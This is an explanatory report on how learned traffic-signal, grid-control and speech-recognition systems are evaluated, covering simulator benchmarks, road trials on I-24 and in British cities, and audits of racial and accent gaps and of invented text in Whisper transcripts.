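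Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, found a large difference between busy and quiet hours. They simulated five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and trained policies only on the morning peak. In some training runs, the share of drivers making each turn stayed fixed. The team suspected that policies trained this way would memorise a timetable, so it varied the shares at random in other runs.

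| Controller | Average travel time, peak | Average travel time, late evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 384 s | 129 s |
| Max-pressure | 266 s | 127 s |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 250 s | 130 s |
| Learned, varied turning shares | 231 s | 124 s |

The learned controllers in the table also receive information from neighbouring junctions. With varied turning shares, the gain over fixed timing was 40 per cent at the peak and 4 per cent in the evening. With constant shares, the learned controller was slightly worse than fixed timing in the evening. Both results come from a model that includes only four-wheeled vehicles, a significant omission in Taiwan, where scooters are very common.

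### Four ways for a street to differ from a simulator

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides this gap into four kinds of mismatch and tests each one separately.

| Mismatch | An instance from the benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | a broken detector reports zero for the whole hour | a full lane looks empty |
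| Action | a countdown display delays each change of lights | the green comes too late for the queue that prompted it |
| Dynamics | in rain, drivers accelerate at 0.75 instead of 2.6 metres per second squared | queues clear more slowly than in training |
| Reward | the city also wants fewer emissions or near-collisions | a policy trained only to shorten queues ignores them |

The benchmark covers 33 settings of these mismatches on ten road networks. The networks model places in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, and each has between 1 and 16 signals. The team used two kinds of learned controller. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PressLight builds on the max-pressure formula.

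The team trained each policy in one simulator, CityFlow, and then used it to control traffic in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They first adjusted the two simulators until average travel times differed by at most about 19 seconds. They then introduced one mismatch at a time and ran the policy with no remedy and with each remedy designed for that mismatch, 18 in all.

The countdown delay hurt performance the most. For example, if a policy makes a decision every 10 seconds and each decision takes 40 seconds to reach the lights, a green requested for a waiting queue at time 0 begins at 40 seconds. The queue has cleared by 55. The policy observes the empty road at 60 and requests another phase, which begins at 100. By then the light has been green for 45 seconds with nobody using it, although every decision was reasonable given the traffic at the time.

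The best remedies for this predict the traffic at the time a decision takes effect, and give the policy that prediction instead of the current queue. They removed most of the added travel time, even though they were designed for a delay of 20 seconds and the real delay was up to 60. Training a policy with the delay but without prediction helped much less.

Delay was both the most harmful mismatch and one of the easiest to correct. Broken detectors caused the smallest typical loss of any sensor problem, but the remedies often made performance worse. On the network with seven signals in Ingolstadt, the team gave each detector a 20 per cent chance of failing. The average travel time under PressLight was 84 seconds with no remedy, and between 155 and 639 seconds with each of the six remedies.

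The worst of these remedies was *domain randomisation*, in which developers vary the simulator at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with many conditions. It worked well elsewhere, for example when the rules of real signal plans forbade some changes of lights. There it was among the more effective remedies, especially when combined with a guard that replaced a forbidden choice with the policy's best permitted one. Kwesiga's and Huang's teams also got better results by varying the traffic in training. The benchmark suggests that varied training is worth trying but that developers need to test it on the particular road and fault.

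Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that remedies tend to work best when they estimate whatever has changed, such as the true number of vehicles behind a noisy sensor reading. They acknowledge exceptions, such as changed driver behaviour, where estimating the new behaviour recovered about as much as training on a wide range of behaviours.

### A collapse in the rain

In the benchmark's detailed results, the DQN controller at a single junction in Bullhead City normally gave an average travel time of 127 seconds in SUMO. In the rain setting this rose to 2,147 seconds, nearly 36 minutes, and only 95 vehicles got through in an hour.

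| Controller at the Bullhead City junction | Average travel time in rain |
|---|---|
| DQN, no remedy | 2,147 s |
| DQN, with any of the four remedies | 131–137 s |
| PressLight, no remedy | 141 s |
| Fixed timing | 208 s |
| Max-pressure | 288 s |

The top row shows that a policy can perform well in its training conditions and then fail almost completely after a change that fixed timing handles without trouble. It does not show that learned controllers in general are dangerous in bad weather, nor do the next two rows show that they generally beat older methods. Every learned result comes from training with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices a program makes. Another seed might have produced a DQN policy that coped with rain, or a PressLight policy that did not.

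Hand-written rules can fail badly too. On a Cologne network with three signals, where each detector had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the average travel time was 1,384 seconds under max-pressure and 108 seconds under PressLight without a remedy. Max-pressure probably treated lanes with dead detectors as empty and kept the vehicles in them waiting. Fixed timing averaged 169 seconds whether or not the detectors worked, because it doesn't use them.

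### When gridlock scored well

To test reward mismatch, the team trained policies on the usual traffic measures and then scored them on objectives that also included emissions, near-collisions or fairness. Its first fairness objective was flawed because it scored gridlock above a policy that was actually fair. The objective combined queue length with the difference in how many vehicles had got through from each approach. That difference is 100 if 300 vehicles get through from one approach and 200 from another, but zero if gridlock lets only 5 through from each.

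The team corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting time, which becomes very large in gridlock. A simulator is a good place to discover such a mistake, because a city that used the original formula to reward a live controller might not notice the problem until real traffic jammed.

No existing remedy dealt with a mismatched reward, so the team built three. The only one that improved on the original policy used trial runs to estimate how much weight each measure had in the new objective, then retrained the policy using those estimates. It also kept the original policy as a candidate and deployed whichever scored best, so it could never do worse than no remedy. The other two had no such fallback and typically did worse.

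### What a second simulator cannot show

The main limit of *Sim2Signal* is that its "real" environment is also a simulator. This makes it possible to isolate each mismatch, but the two environments differ only in ways that somebody thought of and could write down. The benchmark has no pedestrians or lane closures, and apart from some combined sensor faults, it does not test mismatches together, such as a broken detector during a snowstorm. Its results are therefore better evidence about which faults can ruin a policy than about how a policy would perform on a given street.

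Field data support some of the chosen faults. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter returned no data and the rest were missing 29 per cent of their measurements on average. The settings in which half or more of the detectors fail are stress tests.

Safety is especially hard to measure this way. SUMO's drivers brake in an emergency where real ones might crash, so counting crashes would reveal almost nothing. The benchmark instead counts near-collisions, using the time until a vehicle would hit the one in front:

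time to collision = distance between them ÷ difference in speed

If a car travelling at 12 metres per second is 10 metres behind one travelling at 4, the time to collision is 10 ÷ (12 − 4) = 1.25 seconds. This is below the 1.5-second threshold, so it counts as a conflict. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so a policy could score well and still endanger a driver turning across oncoming traffic.

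### Speech leaderboards

Speech benchmarks use recordings of real people, so they avoid the simulator's problems with physics and driver behaviour, but they contain only certain kinds of speech. When Radford and colleagues introduced Whisper, they compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The two had the same word error rate on clear readings from LibriSpeech, but their error rates differed on other speech.

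| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobook readings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Telephone calls between friends and relatives | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversation at dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |

A buyer who looked only at the first row would think the two recognisers equally good. Background noise could reverse a ranking. Several recognisers beat Whisper when very little noise was added to the audiobook readings, but Whisper beat all of them in loud pub noise.

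Newer recognisers make fewer errors, but they still do worse on calls and meetings than on clear readings. The Open ASR Leaderboard, which Srivastav and colleagues maintain, ranks recognisers by their average error rate over several English test sets. In its 2025 results, Whisper large-v3 averaged about 7.4 per cent, with about 2 per cent on clear audiobook readings, 11 per cent on company earnings calls with many different accents, and 16 per cent on meetings. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which led the ranking in the middle of that year, averaged 5.6 per cent, with 1.6 per cent on the clear readings and about 10 per cent on both calls and meetings.

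The newer system was less than half a percentage point better on clear readings, but almost six points better on meetings. Clear readings are now nearly useless for telling good recognisers apart. The average is more informative, but no customer has the mixture of recordings it is based on. For a council that wants transcripts of its meetings, the meeting score is a better guide, and a test on its own recordings, with its own microphones and local place names, is better still.

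### Competitions in running a grid

The best-known tests of learned control for electricity networks are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE began in 2019. A competitor's program must keep a simulated network running while demand and renewable output change. At each step, usually five minutes of simulated time, it can do nothing, switch a line on or off, or change the connections inside a substation. Some editions also let it change generator output. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. If this leads to a blackout, the run ends early.

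The winning programs relied heavily on hand-written parts. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2021) describes the program that won a 2020 edition. Its learned policy chose new arrangements for substations only when a line came close to its limit. Otherwise, a simple rule left the network alone. This is sensible because most possible actions make a healthy network worse, but it means a person decided when the policy should act.

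Later that year, a team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks of the next edition. An opponent disconnected lines in one track, and the share of renewable energy varied in the other. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) describes how the team's learned policy produced a shortlist of actions. The program then tried each action in a simulation supplied by the organisers and picked one that kept the network within its limits.

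Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) later improved both a learned program from the competitions and a rule-based one in *Managing Power Grids Through Topology Actions*. The main improvement was to prefer arrangements that would remain stable if any one line failed, a standard principle in real control rooms. The two programs then performed about equally well, which raises the question of how much the learning contributed. The learned one was much faster because it had to simulate fewer actions. For a large network and a decision due in a few minutes, that speed could be a good enough reason to use it, even if its actions are no better.

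The competition programs also have an advantage over a real operator, because they check an action with the same kind of calculation that determines what happens next in the simulation. A control room's model can be wrong about which switches are closed or how much power a line is carrying, so an action that looks safe in the model may overload the real line.

A benchmark score in these fields holds only for the conditions and the measure used in the test. The most useful test for a city, a transcription customer or a grid operator therefore uses its own traffic, recordings or network, includes the faults it expects, and compares the learned component with the best hand-written alternative. The test should also report the worst results separately, because an average over ten road networks could hide a junction where traffic stops moving.

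## Trials on working roads

Trials on working roads include the real drivers, weather and broken detectors that a simulator may leave out. But a road can have only one controller at a time, and researchers cannot repeat the same traffic conditions with a different one. They therefore measure a new controller's effect by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it. That estimate depends on the baseline, and several of the large gains reported from road trials look smaller once the baseline is known.

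### Warnings on Interstate 24

Of the traffic controllers described so far, the learned policy that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville has the most detailed public evaluation. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, tested whether the speed limit signs warn drivers of slow traffic in time. Four miles of the road have 276 cameras on tall poles, which record traffic in much finer detail than the roadside radar. Using recordings from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the team calculated the speeds of imaginary westbound cars, with one entering each lane every 15 seconds.

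If the car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30, the lowest limit available. Anything else counted as a missed warning. If the sign showed 30 but the car stayed above 40 mph until the next sign, the warning was false.

For comparison, the team ran the earlier hand-written rule on the same mornings without showing its limits on the signs. It also calculated what the learned policy would have done if it had used speeds from the cameras.

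| Rule | Speed data it used | Slowdowns with a correct warning | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | roadside radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | roadside radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned | cameras, average of all lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | cameras, each lane separately | 96.1% | 1.6% |

Out of 100 slowdowns, the hand-written rule would have missed about 26 and the learned policy missed about 11. Both used the same radar data on the same mornings, so neither traffic growth nor weather can explain the gap. This is the best evidence from I-24 that the learned part made a difference.

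The measure favours the learned policy, though. Its training penalised any limit other than 30 when traffic was moving at 35 mph or less, and the test gives credit only for showing 30. The hand-written rule was meant to roughly match the speed of nearby traffic. A sign showing 40 just before a jam would help drivers somewhat, but it counts as a miss. Engineers had already updated the hand-written rule several times to make it respond faster, and they might have closed part of the gap by making it show 30 sooner.

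The hand-written rule was also tested on traffic reacting to the learned policy's signs. This probably had little effect on the result, but an open-loop test cannot rule out a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation using the radar instead of the cameras to decide when traffic had slowed. The learned policy then scored 98.0 per cent, almost ten points higher, although its decisions were the same. The radar reports 30-second averages from fixed points, and the software averages them again over 90 seconds before the policy receives them. A brief slowdown between two sensors can therefore be missing from both the policy's input and the data used to check its decisions. A road agency with only radar would have measured 98 per cent and could not have known that this was too high.

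Another figure of 98 per cent in accounts of the project is the share of the policy's decisions that no later guard changed. It drops to 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound if one counts the signs with a lower local maximum. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a summary on a research network's website, calls this "98% effectiveness", but the figure does not measure how well the signs worked.

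The learned policy also responded faster to unexpected jams. The team marked 546 such jams by hand in radar records from January to June 2024. The policy lowered the limit less than a minute after a jam began, on average, while the hand-written rule typically took 2.15 minutes. Staff at the traffic centre recorded 337 of these jams in their database, more than nine minutes after they began. They may have known about some of them earlier, so this delay may overstate the policy's advantage over people. Some staff now check the nearest camera for a crash when the signs change unexpectedly.

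### The 26 per cent fall in crashes

Better warnings should prevent crashes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with crashes in the year after. A sign showing the normal maximum speed gives no warning, so the team separately counted crashes that happened while the nearest sign was *active*, meaning that it showed a lower limit. There were no signs in the year before, so the team ran the control software on old radar data to estimate when they would have been active.

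| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The paper's abstract says that the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. The paper never derives this number, but it equals the 14 per cent fall plus the 12 per cent rise. Adding them presumably assumes that crashes would have risen by 12 per cent everywhere without the signs.

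Even if that is true, the two percentages should not be added. A 12 per cent rise from 18.4 gives 20.7 crashes a month, and 15.8 is 24 per cent below that. These figures cover only the times when the signs were active. For the whole road, the same assumption gives an expected total of 47.2 crashes a month, and the actual total of 42.3 is 10 per cent lower.

The assumption depends on sorting the crashes correctly. Crashes in the first row fell by 2.6 a month and those in the second rose by 2.9, so moving about three crashes a month from one row to the other would produce the same pattern with no change in safety. The sorting for the earlier year relied on old radar data. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found those data too limited to fully represent traffic before the signs, and used another source for speeds. Sorting errors could also hide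 part of a real benefit.

Over a year, the first row amounts to about 221 crashes before and 190 after. If crashes are independent, two yearly counts of this size typically differ by about 20 through chance alone, so a difference of 31 suggests a real fall but is not convincing evidence of one. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent between the two years, so crashes per vehicle probably fell by 5 or 6 per cent overall.

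These results don't separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the hand-written rule it replaced. The learned policy took over on 8 March 2024, so the hand-written rule controlled the signs for more than two-thirds of the "after" year. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, which was reasonable for evaluating the signs. But if the signs did prevent crashes that year, the hand-written rule was probably responsible for most of the reduction.

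Most later accounts omit that qualification. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI-based system in its headline with a 14 per cent reduction in crashes on the corridor. That figure comes from the first row of the same table, so it is not a second measurement.

### Later crash studies

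The state's own final report, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), uses a longer period, comparing January 2021 to June 2023 with the following 18 months. Primary crashes fell by 7 per cent, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, while traffic grew by 8 per cent. Fatal crashes fell by 11 per cent, but only from nine a year to eight.

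This comparison includes no other roads, and its baseline starts during the pandemic, when traffic was unusual. Castro and Barbour compared the new system with no decision support system, so any benefit would come from the whole package rather than the choice of algorithm. The engineering firm Stantec led both the project's management and its evaluation.

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, used a stronger design in a state-funded study. They used stretches of Interstates 40 and 65 around Nashville as comparison roads, and a statistical model to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without its new signs. The model predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes and I-24 had 1,130, which is 14.0 per cent fewer. One would expect an effect on rear-end crashes, because the signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue. Crashes that only damaged property were 3.8 per cent below the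 prediction.

Gu and Han report 18.1 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than predicted, but their table lists a prediction of 29.3 and an actual count of 34, which would be an increase. The percentage would be correct if the count were 24, so the 34 may be a misprint. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) repeats the 18.1 per cent figure but gives it as the fall in all crashes, not just those causing serious injuries.

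The possible misprint also affects the economic case. Gu and Han calculate that the project returns $1.13 for every dollar spent, counting only prevented crashes. If the 34 is correct, serious injuries count as a loss instead of a saving, and the return falls to about 75 cents.

Castro and Barbour report a return of $4.98 per dollar for the same corridor. They counted large savings from shorter delays, assumed a 15-year life instead of 10, and gave more weight to benefits in later years. Gu and Han left out delay savings because they found that delays had increased. Median delay per mile in peak hours rose by about 10 per cent eastbound and 41 per cent westbound, and congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier.

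Not all of that can be blamed on the signs. The average westbound journey at peak times had already lengthened by more than three minutes in the year before they went live, and more people were driving into Nashville. The state had also extended some ramps along the route. Gu and Han think that cautious speed limits may have prolonged congestion, but they also credit the signs with slowing the rise in travel times. They had no comparison roads for their delay figures, so they cannot confirm either claim.

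Their yearly crash counts allow a rough comparison between the hand-written and learned rules. A *secondary crash* is one caused by an earlier crash, for example when a driver runs into the queue behind it.

| July to June | Rule controlling the signs | All crashes | Secondary crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | no signs | 1,502 | 116 |
| 2022–23 | no signs | 1,468 | 97 |
| 2023–24 | hand-written until March, then learned | 1,503 | 78 |
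| 2024–25 | learned | 1,543 | 96 |

Zhang and colleagues reported that secondary crashes halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Over nearly the same two years, Gu and Han's counts fell by only about a fifth, from 97 to 78, presumably because the teams identified secondary crashes differently. The number was also falling before there were any signs. It rose to 96 in the first full year of the learned policy, but chance could explain the increase. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that the learned policy prevents more or fewer crashes than the hand-written rule.

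Earlier experience suggests that signs can help without machine learning. Gu and Han cite evaluations of other variable speed limits and lane signs that found 8.9 to 31.6 per cent fewer injury crashes. Zhang and colleagues note that most such systems follow hand-written rules. An algorithm used on the A12 motorway in the Netherlands, based on the theory of how jams move, cleared nearly 80 per cent of the jam waves for which it was activated.

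A direct test would alternate the two rules on I-24, perhaps week by week, and compare the crashes, but it would take a very long time. Roughly 190 crashes a year happen while the signs are active. If the learned policy prevented 10 per cent of them, the expected difference after a full year of data under each rule would be 19 crashes. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about that size between two such yearly counts. The warning test needed only 15 mornings because it included tens of thousands of imaginary trips, but it measured what the signs displayed, not whether anyone avoided a crash.

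### Manchester and Cambridge

British trials of a learned signal controller show how much a result can depend on the condition of the old system. The sensor company Vivacity (now VivaCity) trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulation of local streets. It began testing the controller in Greater Manchester in 2020, with the area's transport authority.

Vivacity's reported gains vary between accounts. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an extract in Highways News from the company's 2021 conference paper, reports 45 per cent less waiting in simulation and early results of 30 per cent shorter journeys on key routes on the street. *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, also written by the company and published in Future Transport News, gives an average reduction of 23 per cent for journeys through a junction. According to a later page from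 Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital programme, the 23 per cent came from one junction in Salford in 2021, while the trials covered 15 junctions over four years. The figure is therefore an average over journeys at one site rather than across the whole trial.

At one Manchester junction, the company ran an A/B test, in which two controllers take turns. This is better than comparing one year with the next, since both controllers face similar traffic. But the result still depends on how well the old controller was working. In the same article, the company says that SCOOT, the hand-written system common in British cities, often loses up to 30 per cent of its performance over time because many authorities cannot afford to recalibrate it.

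Suppose a journey takes 100 seconds under a freshly calibrated controller and 130 seconds under a neglected one. A learned controller that only matches the fresh calibration will cut the neglected controller's journey time by 23 per cent. A gain of this size therefore need not mean that the learned controller is better than a well-maintained older one. The match with the Salford figure is a coincidence, and nothing published shows that the older controller there was in such a poor state.

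Cambridge provided a harder test. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) describes a 12-month pilot at the Robin Hood junction, which used MOVA, and in the busy Hills Road area, which used SCOOT. The planned measures included waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists and journey times for buses and general traffic. VivaCity says the trial compared its camera sensors with ordinary detector loops, and its learned controller with vehicle actuation, MOVA and SCOOT. Testing the sensors and the controller separately was a good choice, because new sensors can improve a junction whichever controller uses their data.

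This time the learned controller was compared with a version of MOVA that engineers had recently recalibrated. The company's chief executive said journey times for motor traffic were similar. VivaCity's page gives a 1 per cent reduction, which is too small to mean much without a measure of how much journey times vary from day to day.

An outside evaluator also assessed the trial. According to VivaCity's account of a talk at a traffic signals conference, the evaluator found that the company's sensors were as accurate as loops, day and night, and gave richer data about road users. The findings listed there include no result for journey times. The evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary, which is unlikely to understate the results.

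The different baselines probably explain much of the gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent, although the junctions and traffic also differed. A council might still find the Salford comparison useful if its old controller is badly calibrated and would otherwise stay that way, but it should also get a price for recalibrating that controller. A learned controller may need similar upkeep, because the company trains it in a simulation of local traffic, and that traffic will change.

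Pedestrians gained more in Cambridge, where their waiting times fell by 30 per cent when the system gave them priority and detected crowds accurately. Much of this gain may have come from the learned sensing, since a loop in the road cannot count people on the pavement. But people decided to give pedestrians priority, and a hand-written rule could presumably use the same counts to turn the pedestrian light green sooner.

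### San Anselmo and Traffic-R1

Much less evidence supports the figure from San Anselmo, California. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that the new controller reduced time spent in traffic at the town's busiest junction by about 30 per cent and saved drivers a combined 91 hours. These numbers imply a total of about 303 hours before the change, but the department does not give the measurement period, name the evaluator or describe the old signal timings.

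A result from one junction can be genuine, but without a baseline a reader cannot tell whether the old timings were good, or whether the trial compared a school term with a holiday. It is also unclear which part of this controller is learned, so the 30 per cent figure is not evidence for machine learning in particular.

The language model Traffic-R1 helps to control ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. Its developers, Zou and colleagues, report that average queues fell by more than 5 per cent on roads that serve over 55,000 drivers a day, and that the workload of the staff who plan the signals fell by more than half. These figures come from the developers themselves, some of whom work at the technology company PCITECH.

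Ordinary variation in traffic could produce a 5 per cent change, so the length of the trial and the choice of comparison days matter a great deal. Traffic-R1 also shares credit for any gain with the separate traffic forecast and the experts' corrections. A plan based on the last 30 days of traffic should usually work better than an old one, whoever drafts it. The saving in staff time may be more valuable than the change in queues, and could be worthwhile even if queues stayed the same.

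### "Up to 33 per cent" in Boston

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest changes to signal timings, which city engineers then accept or reject. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the city had applied Green Light's suggestions at 114 junctions, and that unnecessary stops fell by up to 33 per cent at certain congested ones. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) gives a more tentative figure, a potential reduction in stops of up to 30 per cent, based on early numbers.

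An "up to" figure describes the best junction, and the best result tends to grow with the number of junctions measured. If new timings had no effect, but the measured number of stops typically varied by 10 per cent between periods for other reasons, the largest fall among 114 junctions would still be about 25 per cent.

Boston also published averages. The city worked with INRIX, a traffic-data company, and found 13.5 per cent less delay and 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops across the newly retimed junctions. These averages are far more useful than a maximum because luck at one or two sites cannot produce them, and Google did not do the measuring. The best junction in the announcement, at Beacham Street and Maffa Way, had 34 per cent fewer stops, slightly more than the "up to" figure.

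The averages could still be too high because Green Light makes suggestions for congestion hotspots. Suppose the delay at a junction averages 50 seconds but varies from month to month, and the program selects it after a month at 60. Delay will probably return to about 50 the next month, a fall of 17 per cent even without new timings. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The bias would be much smaller if Google selected junctions that had been congested for many months.

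The city could remove most of this bias by retiming a random half of the suggested junctions now and leaving the others unchanged for three months. Both groups would contain the same kind of hotspot, so the difference between them would be a fair estimate of the new timings' effect.

That would still not show whether the learned model produces better timings than an engineer would. Boston's engineers retimed 81 signals by traditional methods in the same financial year, which would allow a comparison, but the announcement gives no results for them. If delay also fell by about 13 per cent at similarly congested junctions in that group, Green Light's main contribution would be to find junctions that need new timings, and perhaps to save engineers some work, rather than to calculate better timings.

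## Audits of speech recognisers in use

Speech recognisers are much easier to compare than traffic controllers, since anyone with an account can send the same recording to several services. Researchers use this to audit recognisers without access to the weights or the training data. They take recordings that people have carefully transcribed, submit them through the interface that customers use, and compare the output with the human transcripts.

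If the auditors know who is speaking, they can also compare error rates between groups of people. An audit measures the service that customers get, including any checks the company has added around the model. It seldom shows why an error happened, although carefully chosen recordings can rule out some causes.

### Five commercial services in 2020

The best-known audit of this kind is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The team tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on clips from interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 from each group.

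The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. All five services had higher error rates for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had rates of 27 and 15 per cent, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45 and 23 per cent. The gap is even larger in the share of unusable transcripts. If a transcript is unusable once its error rate passes 50 per cent, the services failed on 23 per cent of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6 per cent of those from white speakers.

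The recognisers might have had trouble with the words Black speakers used or with how those words sounded. Between 98 and 99 per cent of the words each group spoke appeared somewhere in the services' output, so vocabulary was not the problem. The team could not inspect the companies' language models, so it tested three public ones. These predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better on average than the white speakers', although they did worse on some features of African American English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor".

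The most direct test used 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| Service | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The wording was identical, so the remaining gap had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues think the companies had probably trained their recognisers on too little audio from Black speakers.

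The gap between Black and white speakers may partly reflect how and where they were recorded. The white speakers were all Californians. The median error rate was highest, at 38 per cent, among Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, whom interviewers had recorded on cassette tape. But tape cannot explain the whole gap, because interviewers in Washington, DC, used digital equipment and the median there was still 31 per cent, compared with 15 and 18 per cent at the two Californian sites. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest dialect features, the median was only 20 per cent. This pattern suggests that dialect accounts for much of the gap.

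### Whether the gap has narrowed

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the regional problem by using speakers only from the Pacific Northwest. Four commercial services had an average error rate of 20 per cent for African American speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. The team reports that the difference is statistically significant, but each group had only four people, so one speaker with a 35 per cent error rate could account for the whole gap if the other three averaged 15. IBM's service had the same error rate, 21 per cent, for both groups. The team ran its tests in 2022, so the results are not evidence about current services.

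The best evidence on newer models comes from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine publicly downloadable recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. The test is like the matched-phrase test on a much larger scale. All nine recognisers had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group.

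| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion weights | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Black speakers would get fewer errors from Qwen3-ASR than from Whisper, even though Qwen3-ASR is much less fair when judged by the ratio. An audit that reported only the ratio would therefore steer them towards Whisper, which would make more errors on their speech.

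Ginjala and colleagues think that larger versions of Whisper have genuinely narrowed the gap. The difference in the table is small enough to be chance, but it is small largely because Whisper did badly on white speakers as well as Black speakers. The error rate for Black speakers was 3.13 times that of the best-served ethnic group, which implies a rate of about 3 per cent for that group.

Error rates have clearly fallen since 2020, although part of the fall comes from testing on read sentences instead of interviews. The relative gap has not reliably narrowed, and in one of the most accurate new models it is wider than it was in 2020.

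The gap also appears in recordings of nurses' home visits, which *Decoding disparities* used to test four recognisers. The best of them, Amazon's general service, had a median error rate of 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Some of these errors were words that the software transcribed correctly but assigned to the wrong speaker.

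Progress on other accents has been uneven. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap in error rates shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two sets. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with the latest releases, to about 9 percentage points.

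With only 16 recognisers, a slow but real improvement could easily miss statistical significance. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points in one accent's error rate, comes from comparing a version of Whisper with MMS, a model that Meta built mainly to cover more languages. A customer who stayed with Whisper would not have encountered it. Even so, Metzger and colleagues found a likely reason why developers overlook such failures. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that developers had published for these models took varied accents into account.

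### How *Careless Whisper* found invented text

Invented text may not show up in the word error rate, so finding it takes a different kind of audit. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some speakers have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often after a stroke, and others form a control group. They talked about their lives, described pictures and retold stories such as Cinderella. The licence allows only research use, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Whisper on these recordings.

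The team cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and sent every clip to OpenAI's service twice, in April and May 2023. They had noticed that Whisper's invented words often differed between runs, so they used a program to pick out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the human transcript. People then checked those clips. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the first transcript continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash.

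The check confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. Some of these clips had invented text in only one of their two transcripts, so the total was 312 of roughly 26,000 transcripts, or 1.2 per cent. The often-quoted figure of 1 per cent comes from this result.

The team classed 38 per cent of the 312 transcripts as explicitly harmful, and some fell into more than one category:

- 19 per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes;
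- 13 per cent contained invented names, relationships or health conditions;
- 8 per cent contained false signs of authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers.

Some of these harms are much more serious than others. A doctor would probably notice and delete "thanks for watching" at the end of a note, but an invented health condition could be mistaken for something the patient said.

The true rate on these recordings was probably higher than 1.4 per cent, because the program did not flag clips in which Whisper invented the same words both times. Stock phrases seem especially likely to repeat in this way.

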